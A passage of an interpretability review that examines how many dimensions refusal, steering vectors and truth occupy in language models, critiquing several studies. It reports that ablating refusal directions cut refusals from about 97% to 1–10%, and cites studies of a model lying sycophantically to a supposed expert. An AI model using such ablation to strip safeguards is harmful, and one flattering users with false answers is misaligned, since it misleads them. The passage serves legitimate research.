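Unlike a psychologist, who can't observe a factor, an interpretability researcher can observe every number in an activation. A projection on a direction is a weighted sum of those numbers, so it has one exact value for every prompt. Factor analysts call a weighted sum of the observed scores a component, and Steiger points out that components don't have this kind of indeterminacy. Nothing in activation space corresponds to D and E trading places, and Guttman's formula doesn't apply to a refusal direction.

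Factor indeterminacy could apply to a vector proposed as the common core of several directions. Suppose each of 11 refusal directions were a multiple of one core vector plus a part unique to that direction, with the core and all the unique parts perpendicular to each other. If every pair of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, two equally valid core vectors could have a similarity as low as 0.83 (own calculation). Here too, researchers are better placed than psychologists, because they can steer a model with each candidate and compare the results.

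Exact projections don't reveal which direction the later layers use. A different argument for non-uniqueness concerns this causal question.

### Vectors that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behavior can never determine a unique steering vector. Their argument starts from the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. A small steering vector v changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a matrix in which each row is the gradient of one token's logit.

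Suppose a nonzero vector v₀ has no effect on the later layers, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ has the same effect as adding v. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. For example, if J keeps only the first two of three numbers, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 7) change the output in the same way.

This resembles the earlier argument that a single score has a single gradient, but it requires much more. Nearly every direction leaves one score unchanged, whereas v₀ must leave the logits of all tokens unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in each activation and many more tokens in its vocabulary. Its Jacobian therefore has more rows than columns, and a matrix of that shape may or may not have such a direction, depending on the model.

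The Jacobian differs between prompts, so v₀ must also have no effect on the later layers for any prompt. In the three-feature model of refusal, the fraud and physical-harm features don't affect the refusal score on a malware prompt. But each feature affects the score on some kind of prompt, so every direction has an effect on at least some prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognize that different prompts could shrink the set of directions that have no effect. They argue that this doesn't happen when the output depends on the same few directions for every prompt, but they don't measure whether it does.

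### Experiments on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Each vector was the difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts. Separate classifiers scored how strongly the models' replies showed each trait. The team compared scores using Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

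In the first experiment, they added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each steering vector. Across ten such vectors, the average d was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every combination of model and trait. With 100 prompts in each condition, chance would produce an average of about 0.11 (own calculation), so there is little sign that the added vectors changed the traits.

But this is weak evidence of non-uniqueness. The steering vectors kept their original lengths, and a difference of means can be much longer than one. If a steering vector had length 10, adding the random unit vector would leave a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the original, so the two would be nearly the same. We would also expect this result if exactly one direction controlled each trait, since a random perpendicular vector would have no component along that direction.

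Venkatesh and Kurapath's other results were less uniform than their conclusion suggests. When they tried 50 random directions for each trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations and reached 0.29. In another test on several kinds of prompt, d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to compute the vectors. They attribute this to the greater variance of the classifiers' scores for these traits. But calculating d involves dividing by the standard deviation, so more variable scores should usually make it smaller.

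#### Two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54

The team also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the activations on the same prompts. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the absolute value of d between the two sets of steered replies never exceeded 0.25. The team considers the sentiment vectors in Llama the most striking case, with a similarity of −0.54 and a d of 0.19, and describes them as pointing in nearly opposite directions.

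A cosine of −0.54 corresponds to an angle of 123 degrees, far from the 180 degrees between opposite vectors. The sign is also arbitrary, as it is for any principal component, so the same analysis could have produced a cosine of 0.54.

More importantly, the two vectors could have equal effects because neither has much effect. The reported d values can't rule this out, because they compare the two steered conditions with each other and not with an unsteered model. Both vectors could raise positive sentiment, since a direction halfway between them would have a cosine similarity of 0.48 with each (own calculation). But the first principal component might instead reflect the prompts' topics and have no effect on sentiment. Comparing each steered condition with an unsteered model would distinguish these cases.

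#### Effects on the logits

In a more demanding test, described in an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the added perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector and measured the distance between the resulting lists of logits. They also measured how far the logits moved when a random vector of the same length replaced the steering vector. The last column of the table is a prediction explained below (own calculation).

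| Model and trait | No steering to steering | Steering to steering plus perpendicular vector | Steering to random vector | Predicted value for random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 44 | 41 | 58 | 60 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 68 | 63 | 86 | 92 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113 | 118 | 166 | 164 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53 | 53 | 73 | 75 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 76 | 65 | 97 | 100 |
| Llama, formality | 119 | 64 | 137 | 135 |
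| Llama, sentiment | 88 | 62 | 101 | 107 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 227 | 239 |
| Llama, politeness | 117 | 99 | 144 | 153 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 128 | 147 |

Adding the perpendicular vectors moved the logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as steering itself had. In Qwen, the two distances were nearly equal for most traits. If the later layers ignored the added vectors, the second column of distances would be close to zero. These vectors are not equivalent by the paper's definition, which requires identical outputs.

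Venkatesh and Kurapath also emphasize that adding the perpendicular vector moved the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far as switching to the random vector. They take this as confirmation that the perpendicular additions are less disruptive, but the two changes differ in size. Adding a perpendicular vector of length L changes the activation by L. Replacing a steering vector of length L with a random one of the same length changes it by about √2 × L, because the two vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the logits moved in proportion to the size of the change, the ratio would be about 1/√2, or 0.71, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

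Llama's ratios are lower because its steering vectors had larger effects than random ones. The prediction in the table accounts for this by combining the first two distances as the perpendicular sides of a right triangle. It is within 15 percent of the measured value in every row, so the comparison with random vectors adds almost no information beyond the first two columns.

The trait scores and the logits can both be right, because adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector may produce text that is just as formal but says something else, a difference that a formality score would not measure.

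#### Estimating how much the model ignores

The paper reports that 86 to 94 percent of activation space has no effect on the output. The team derived this figure from activations recorded on 200 prompts, not from the Jacobian. They counted the dimensions in which the activations varied noticeably and found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen.

Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions around their average. The method would therefore have classified at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions and 90 percent of Qwen's 2,048 as ignored, regardless of how the models used them (own calculation). The published percentages are lower, apparently only because of an error. They match the results of dividing by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions, and the correct division gives 93 to 99 percent.

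Steering along a direction in which activations rarely vary can also have a large effect. The dormant unit in Makelov and colleagues' copying network was always 0, yet changing it changed the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't verify whether the directions they counted are the ones later layers ignore.

### What the argument supports and what would narrow the choice

Even without the experiments, the mathematical argument supports the conclusion that if the later layers ignore some direction on all prompts, no amount of data on the effects of small steering vectors can be used to determine how much of that direction belongs in the vector. This is true even if only one direction causes the behavior. If formality depended on exactly one direction, for example, infinitely many vectors would still increase it equally, because each could contain a different amount of the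 ignored direction.

This kind of ambiguity is easy to resolve by choosing the shortest of the vectors with the same effect, which is the only one with no ignored part. In the example with three numbers, it is (1, 2, 0). Factor analysts can't do this, because removing the arbitrary remainder from a factor leaves the best estimate, which isn't a valid factor. The shortest vector describes what affects the output, but it may not describe how the model represents the concept, because activations can naturally vary along directions that the next weights ignore, as Wu and colleagues argued about patching.

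Researchers could find the ignored part by extending the average outer product of gradients from one score to all the logits, which means averaging JᵀJ (the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian) over many varied prompts. Small changes along directions with eigenvalues of zero have no effect on the logits for any of those prompts. Many eigenvalues would probably be small but not zero, so researchers would have to decide how small an effect to disregard.

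Ablation can also distinguish vectors that have identical effects when added. Suppose the later layers use only the first of two numbers in an activation. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) raises that number by 1 in both cases. But if the activation is (3, 0), ablating the direction of (1, 0) reduces the first number to 0, while ablating the direction of (1, 1) leaves (1.5, −1.5), which only halves it (own calculation). The argument about ignored vectors therefore applies to steering, and a researcher who also reports ablations has more information.

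When researchers count only refusals, vectors with different effects on the model look equivalent, such as (1, 1, 1) and (5, 0, 0) in the three-feature model. This is the ambiguity that matters most for refusal, and neither remedy resolves it. Comparing the full set of logits would distinguish the vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest constraints that might select a unique vector, such as preferring sparse or statistically independent features, or requiring a vector to work the same way across different kinds of prompts. They didn't test whether any of these works. A preference for sparse features has the same weakness as Thurstone's simple structure, because it can select a vector even in a model that doesn't organize its features sparsely. Consistency across prompts is easier to check, since researchers can compute a vector from one set of prompts and test its predicted effects on another.

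## Counting dimensions with methods that can return more than one

Comparing two groups returns one direction no matter what the model contains, so it can't count dimensions. Several other methods could return two, ten or eighty. Some count the ways activations vary, and others count the directions that affect behavior, so they can return very different numbers for the same model without contradicting each other.

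### Effective rank

The effective rank of a set of vectors, such as one activation for each refused request, is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen percentage of their total squared length. Principal component analysis divides that total among perpendicular directions, which are counted from the largest share to the smallest. If the shares are 70, 20, 6 and 4 percent, the effective rank is 2 for a target of 80 percent and 3 for a target of 95 percent. The stable rank, a variant without a target, divides the total by the largest share, which gives 1.4 here.

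The number of dimensions a method finds depends on the prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations on wrongly refused harmless requests needed substantially more components to reach 80 percent than activations on refused harmful ones. The paper suggests that a small set of directions may not capture over-refusal. But the harmless requests may simply have been more varied, which would raise the effective rank of their activations even if a single direction triggered every refusal.

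The number of dimensions also depends on how the model was trained. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can raise the stable rank and make ablating the refusal direction less effective.

### How chat formatting inflated the count

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) measured the effective rank of the activation changes between a base model and its chat version. Nakamura subtracted the base model's activation from the chat model's for each of 200 harmful requests, then counted the directions needed to reach 95 percent.

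Chat models normally receive a request inside a template, with markers for the start and end of the user's turn, while base models receive plain text. The subtraction therefore mixes the effects of training with those of the markers. Giving both models the same template reduced the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. Where necessary, the table converts Nakamura's published ratios to numbers of directions (own calculation).

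| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different formatting | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Same formatting | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Same formatting, shared mean removed | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Same formatting, harmless requests | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| English against French | 32–33 | 31–37 | not reported |

These are averages over layers, and they hide large differences. In Qwen, the corrected rank was 5 at one layer and 49 at another.

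Training had shifted the activations on all the harmful requests in a similar way. This shared shift made up most of the total, so only a few more directions were needed to reach 95 percent. Removing it raised the count in the third row, because the remaining total consists only of differences between requests, which are spread over many directions.

Nakamura considers this remainder consistent with the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. The remainder is weak evidence for the cones, since the shift could vary with a request's topic or wording without affecting refusal. The figures of 76 to 80 may also depend on the number of requests. Nakamura checked this only with the mean included, where doubling the sample from 100 to 200 raised the rank by just one or two. Pure noise would give about 185 with 200 requests (own calculation), so the remainder has some structure, but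 more requests might still raise the figures.

Low rank isn't specific to safety either. The changes on harmless factual questions were also low-rank, as were the contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements. Twelve directions out of 4,096 is less striking given that the contrast between English and French takes only about 32.

#### Recovering the refusal direction

Matching the templates corrected the rank, but the largest component still had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the difference-of-means refusal direction. Nakamura then subtracted the average change on harmless requests. This raised the similarity to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen, and raised the effective rank to between 41 and 59.

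Part of that agreement follows from how the two quantities are defined. The refusal direction in the comparison is the chat model's difference of means. After the subtraction, the average of the vectors is that same difference minus the base model's difference of means on the same requests. If the base model's difference were zero, the average would match the refusal direction exactly (own calculation).

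### Comparing the data with random data

Effective rank needs an arbitrary target. Psychologists had a similar problem with an old rule that kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1 in any finite sample. In *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, Horn (1965) proposed comparing the eigenvalues with those from random data, a method now called parallel analysis.

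*Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes how parallel analysis works. A researcher generates, say, 100 random datasets with as many variables and observations as the real data, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The researcher then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the average largest random one, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on, and keeps factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed its random counterpart. According to *Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of surveys, studies that compare rules for choosing the number of factors consistently find parallel analysis better than keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above one.

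Parallel analysis can still miss factors. *Searching for G*, a study of the dimensions behind a reasoning test, warns that the version based on principal components tends to return a single component when several factors are highly correlated. Suppose ten tests measure two abilities, five tests each, and the abilities have a correlation of 0.8. If tests of the same ability correlate at 0.5, tests of different abilities correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are then 5, 1 and eight values of 0.5. With 200 people, the second-largest eigenvalue from random data is about 1.25, which is greater than 1, so parallel analysis keeps only one factor (own calculation).

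Testing more people wouldn't help, because the random eigenvalues would approach 1 and the one from the real data still wouldn't exceed them. The eigenvalues of ten tests must add up to 10, so a large first factor in the real data makes the others smaller, while the random data have no such factor. The other nine real eigenvalues average 0.56, so a value of 1 is large by comparison.

The 11 refusal directions of Joad and colleagues fall into two groups. The average similarities within and between these groups imply a first eigenvalue of about 6.6 and a second of about 1.6, while 11 random directions in Gemma's activation space would have eigenvalues of at most about 1.1. Parallel analysis would therefore keep at least two factors (own calculation).

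However, comparing with random data only tests whether the directions have anything in common, so parallel analysis would keep a factor that came entirely from the shared pool of harmless prompts. A fairer comparison would replace the random data with directions computed from the same pool and unrelated kinds of requests that the model answers.

### Removing one direction after another

Effective rank and parallel analysis measure variation, whether or not the model uses it. To measure effects on behavior, a researcher can remove the first direction on a list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and record the behavior each time.

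Nakamura did this with the components of the template-matched changes and 100 new harmful requests per model. In Gemma, removing one direction almost eliminated refusals. The other models needed many more:

| Directions removed | Llama, refusals | Qwen, refusals | Llama, refusals after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| 1 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| 3 | 80% | 54% | 94% |
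| 5 | 92% | 24% | 93% |
| 10 | 66% | 6% | 96% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 87% |
| 50 | 3% | 1% | 95% |

Nakamura scored refusals by matching keywords and reports that a language model judge agreed with the keyword method on all 150 Llama replies in a check. But Nakamura also reports that the judge classified seven replies as compliant even though they contained a refusal phrase, which the keyword method would have counted as refusals. These statements can't both be right, though seven disagreements wouldn't change the overall pattern.

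The components' order by variance did not match their order by effect. In a separate test on Llama, removing only the first component reduced refusals to 84 percent, while removing only the second left them at 99 percent. Llama's refusals also rose when Nakamura removed five directions instead of three. This can happen if some directions make refusal less likely. For example, if a model refuses when a − b is above a threshold, removing a reduces refusals and removing b increases them.

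*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that one dimension was enough to stop safety refusals in the same Llama model, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model's refusals depend on 20 dimensions. The two results are compatible if the single dimension is spread over many of Nakamura's components, as the direction w was spread over the five edges of a cone. A removal curve therefore gives the number of directions needed from a particular list, which can be much larger than the smallest number that would work.

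A better list of directions gives a lower count of dimensions. The gradient method that Winninger used ranks directions by their effect on a predictor of refusal. The first direction mattered most, and removing only the second to fifth worked much less well than removing all five.

Nakamura also trained small networks to obey a safety rule, and found that effective rank doesn't predict how well the rule survives the removal of directions. Two versions each had an effective rank of roughly 51 out of 128 dimensions. One still obeyed the rule after Nakamura removed 80 directions, while the other obeyed it only 10 percent of the time after losing 40.

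### Contrasts among several groups

Comparing k groups gives at most k − 1 directions, so a count below that limit is informative. In an informal replication posted on a forum, three components accounted for 90 percent of the variation among five refusal directions, one for each kind of harm. The refusal directions therefore differ along more than one dimension, but five vectors can span at most five dimensions.

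Concepts with many values allow a better test. Appapogu and colleagues chose animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years for their benchmark, MAXBENCH. Each method they tested produces a shape in activation space, such as a line, a subspace or a curve. They drew random points from the shape, moved a model's activations toward each point, and had a language model judge the resulting text. The overall score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how fluent the text is, how well it follows the original instruction, whether it mentions the concept, and how varied the examples of the concept are.

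| Method, in Gemma 3 1B | Mentions the concept | Variety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one direction | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Five kinds of subspace centered on the concept's average | 1.50–1.64 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude from the subspaces' higher scores that a single direction does not capture such concepts well, but the number of dimensions may explain little of the difference. The centered subspaces' scores barely changed between one dimension and 16. The single direction produced nearly as much variety as the subspaces, and it scored lower mainly because its text mentioned the concept less often.

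The sampling may explain some of that loss. The benchmark draws coefficients from a normal distribution around zero. If it does the same for a single direction, as its description implies, half the points lie on the side away from the concept. A centered subspace doesn't have this problem, because every point starts from the concept's average.

In the larger models, random points around the average did substantially worse, so the choice of directions matters more there. Asking for the concept beat every steering method overall in those models. For days of the week, a curve fitted through all seven days in order scored highest in Gemma 3 27B (1.93), but in Llama 3.1 8B it scored 1.71, below all five kinds of subspace.

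### Features that cannot be split

A count of several dimensions doesn't show whether they jointly represent one fact. A model might store two separate facts along two directions, or one fact that needs a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test to distinguish these cases.

A feature in their sense maps each input on which it is active to a point in one or more dimensions. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while parts representing different dog breeds are never active together. A feature that can't be split this way is irreducible.

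The four seasons show how the choice of axes matters. Spaced evenly around a circle, they lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes these to the four combinations (±0.71, ±0.71). If the seasons are equally common, the two new coordinates are independent, so the circle splits into two yes/no features. Seven weekdays can't split this way because independent coordinates would have to form a grid, and since seven is prime, the only grid with seven points is a straight line (own calculation).

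Real activations never meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two indices. The separability index is the least information shared by the two coordinates under any rotation, which is zero when the parts are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which is high when the parts are rarely active together. The researchers grouped similar dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders and computed both indices for each group. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and all three formed circles in calendar order.

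They also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as "Which day is two days from Monday?" The team moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 of the 49 questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

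The circle doesn't imply a continuous quantity. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Moving activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the circle's plane moved it by one to two hours.

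Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activations toward the center of the circle, and didn't fill the gaps either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The arrangement still takes two dimensions to describe, but there is little evidence that points between the days represent anything.

The mixture index would hardly have revealed this, because seven equally common points score 0.29 and a continuous ring scores 0.22 with the band that Engels and colleagues used (own calculation). Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and that it is unclear why they found so few interpretable features of this kind.

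The test can give a lower dimension count for refusal than the other methods. In the three-feature model, refusal depends on three dimensions, but no two of the features are ever active together, so the test classifies them as three one-dimensional features rather than one three-dimensional feature.

### When one vector is a poor approximation

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests a simpler check. For each of 36 behaviors, the study computed a steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat from the differences within 250 pairs of examples. Steering made the intended answer less likely on roughly a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent depending on the behavior.

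Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the steering vector shorter. The typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences are equally long, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25 (own calculation).

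So even in the best cases, the steering vector accounts for only about a quarter (0.5²) of the differences' total squared length. The differences would have an effective rank well above 1, yet one vector steers these behaviors fairly reliably.

The study attributes poor reliability to the inability of a single direction to approximate some behaviors. It bases this partly on the finding that no way of writing the training prompts was clearly more reliable than the rest. Low agreement could also mean that the model barely represents the behavior, or that the examples differ in irrelevant ways. If the problem is too few dimensions, steering with several directions should reverse the effect on fewer questions.

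### One, twelve or seventy-nine dimensions

In Nakamura's Llama results, the effective rank of the same changes in activations depends on the target percentage and on whether the shared mean is removed. With a target of 95 percent, the rank is 12, or 78 after the shared mean is removed. With a target of 80 percent, it is 1 in the layers Nakamura checked.

A simple example reproduces this pattern. Suppose the total squared length of the changes on 200 requests is 100. The shared mean accounts for 84, and the differences between requests lie along 91 other perpendicular directions. Eleven of these account for 1 each, and the other 80 account for 0.0625 each, or 5 together.

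With the mean included, one direction already exceeds 80 percent, and adding the eleven medium-sized directions brings the total to exactly 95. Without the mean, the total is 16, and 95 percent of that is 15.2. The eleven medium-sized directions provide 11, and it takes 68 of the small ones to provide the remaining 4.2, which makes 79. Other definitions give other answers (own calculation):

| Definition | Mean included | Mean removed |
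|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, 80 percent | 1 | 40 |
| Effective rank, 90 percent | 7 | 66 |
| Effective rank, 95 percent | 12 | 79 |
| Stable rank | 1.2 | 16 |
| Parallel analysis, 4,096 numbers per activation | 12 | 11 |

None of these numbers depends on how the model decides to refuse. Suppose refusal depends on only one of the 80 small directions. Ablating that direction would stop every refusal, so the causal count is one. But a researcher who removed directions in order of size would first remove the shared mean and the eleven medium-sized directions without effect, and would report at least 13 dimensions.

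## Truthfulness and emergent misalignment

Researchers have also reported single directions for truthfulness and for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow training on a narrow harmful task. As with refusal, later studies found more than one dimension. But studies of truthfulness and emergent misalignment more often compute a direction from one kind of data and test it on another, which is useful because the method doesn't guarantee that the direction will work on the new data.

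### One truth direction, then two

Marks and Tegmark studied short statements whose truth or falsehood a model has very likely learned, about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. In the activations of Llama 2 models, true and false statements formed separate clusters, and probes trained on one subject often worked on others. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words.

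One of Marks and Tegmark's controls is a reason to be careful about what a truth direction represents. They computed a difference-of-means vector between likely and unlikely final words in text that states no facts. In Llama 2 13B, adding this vector moved the model's verdict on false statements about Spanish words 70 percent of the way to its verdict on true ones, compared with 77 percent for a vector computed from true and false statements about cities. Yet the likelihood vector classified truth poorly, and did worse than chance on some subjects. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it changed the verdicts on Spanish words because likely translations are mostly true.

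Statements containing "not" were harder to explain with one direction. In a plot for the same model, true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, while their negations separated along another, roughly perpendicular axis. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explained such failures with two directions. As Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) describe the proposal in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, true and false statements differ along one direction whatever their wording, and along a second direction that reverses when a statement contains "not".

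Let the difference between true and false statements have length g along the general direction and p along the reversing one, and let the two directions be perpendicular. The difference of means is then (g, p) for ordinary statements and (g, −p) for negated ones. The cosine similarity between these vectors is

(g² − p²)/(g² + p²),

which is zero when g = p (own calculation). When p is larger, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on ordinary statements will tend to call true negations false. If a researcher pools equal numbers of both kinds, the reversing part cancels, and the difference of means is (g, 0), a single direction again. This design also can't return more than two truth dimensions, because it compares true with false statements only twice.

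Poulis and colleagues measured both parts at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In an early layer, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the reversing direction. If these shares are proportional to p² and g², the cosine rises from about −0.6 to 0 and then toward 1 (own calculation).

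Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional result comes from a transitional stage in the model's processing. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in Llama 2 13B, where the axes for statements about cities and for their negations started as opposites, became perpendicular and finally aligned. The number of truth dimensions a researcher finds therefore depends on where in the network they look.

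The truth directions that probes find also depend on the task. Poulis and colleagues' probes became nearly perfect in the early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers for arithmetic and for counting how many cities on a list are in a given country. The probes also transferred less well when judging a statement required more steps, and asking the model to judge correctness changed the directions.

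Some of the trouble with negation probably came from the models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on ordinary statements about six subjects and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B and beat chance on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B.

Bao and colleagues also repeated the basic experiment on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the trained weights. So the probes detected a truth signal that the model learned in training rather than creating one, but this control doesn't show whether that signal has one dimension or several.

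#### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a single axis can only represent a statement as true, false or somewhere in between. They added statements that a model has no basis for judging because they describe invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist. In 16 models, they trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false ones from all others.

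They argue that if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of −1. The directions were less opposed. With the best method, their effective rank was 1.93, on a scale where 1 means a single line and 2 means perpendicular directions.

But the third group can produce this result by itself. Suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0), and the average statement about an invented thing at (0, 1.73). Truth then lies on the first axis, and the second axis only marks unfamiliar names. Subtracting the average of the other two groups from each of the first two averages gives (1.5, −0.87) for true statements and (−1.5, −0.87) for false ones, which have a cosine similarity of only −0.5 (own calculation).

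The study is good evidence that models don't place unknown statements midway between true and false ones, so a probe that can only label statements true or false is a bad tool for unknown ones. It is weak evidence that truth and falsehood themselves need two dimensions.

Contrary to the earlier pattern, the difference of means is not always the best steering vector, even for truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured how much more steering changed the probability of correct answers than that of random ones. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations for their probe's "true" direction and 0.41 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, but only 0.16 for the difference of means.

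### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model can have general and specific truth directions at the same time. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and tested five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as how many sides a triangle has
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
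- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, meaning whether an action is wrong

They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched from its original answer to the expert's, which it did 8.5 percent of the time. In the matching honest cases, the expert preferred the answer the model had already given.

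For expectation-inverted lying, the team told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then go against what the user expects, so the team labeled them as lies.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| any one kind | new examples of the same kind | above 0.95 |
| definitional truth | empirical truth | 0.99 |
| one of the five kinds of truth | the two kinds of lying | about 0.55 |
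| sycophantic lying | definitional truth | 0.60 |
| expectation-inverted lying | the five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| everything together | each kind | close to the best single-kind probe |

Reversing the predictions of the probe that scored 0.28 would give 0.72, so the probe did more than fail to transfer. It picked up something related to ordinary truth with the sign flipped, which makes sense because true statements have the opposite label in its training data.

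The strong transfer among the five kinds of truth may come partly from the word "not". A language model wrote most of the false statements by altering true ones, sometimes by adding "not", so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that word. This can't explain all of the transfer, because transfer to and from the ethical examples was also good. Those examples come from another collection, in which the reply is that an action is wrong or not wrong, and either reply can be true.

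#### What a probe trained on everything can show

Ying and colleagues take the success of the probe trained on all the datasets as proof that general truth directions exist. They are right if a general direction is any direction that separates true from false in every dataset, but it doesn't follow that the model has a general representation of truth.

In the three-feature model of refusal, for example, a probe trained only on malware prompts is useless for fraud, but the direction (1, 1, 1) works for every kind of harmful prompt. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. A stricter test would be to train a probe on all kinds but one and try it on the kind left out.

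To separate general from specific directions, the team applied INLP in several stages. INLP repeatedly trains a probe and removes its direction. On all the data together, it found five perpendicular directions that each worked on every kind. The first was between 85 and 100 percent accurate, depending on the dataset. The team then removed further directions that only some kinds shared. Finally, they found four directions for each kind that were accurate on that kind and close to chance on the others.

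INLP can return several directions for one noisy feature, so finding five directions doesn't show that there are five general truth features. The specific directions are more informative. Poor transfer between kinds of statement was expected, because the procedure had already removed most of what the kinds shared, but the probes still worked well on their own kind, which was not guaranteed. Some of these directions may still reflect how the statements in one dataset were worded.

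The team found intermediate cases by using LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind, but now transferred to only some of the others.

Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the kinds of truth other than ethical truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but in the chat versions it fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. The same change appeared in Qwen models only when the team constrained the probes more strongly.

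#### Steering with general and specific directions

The steering test used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions. For each question, it measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the specific directions raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since they multiply the ratio by about 1.05 and 0.93 (own calculation), and the comparison involves only one general direction in one model.

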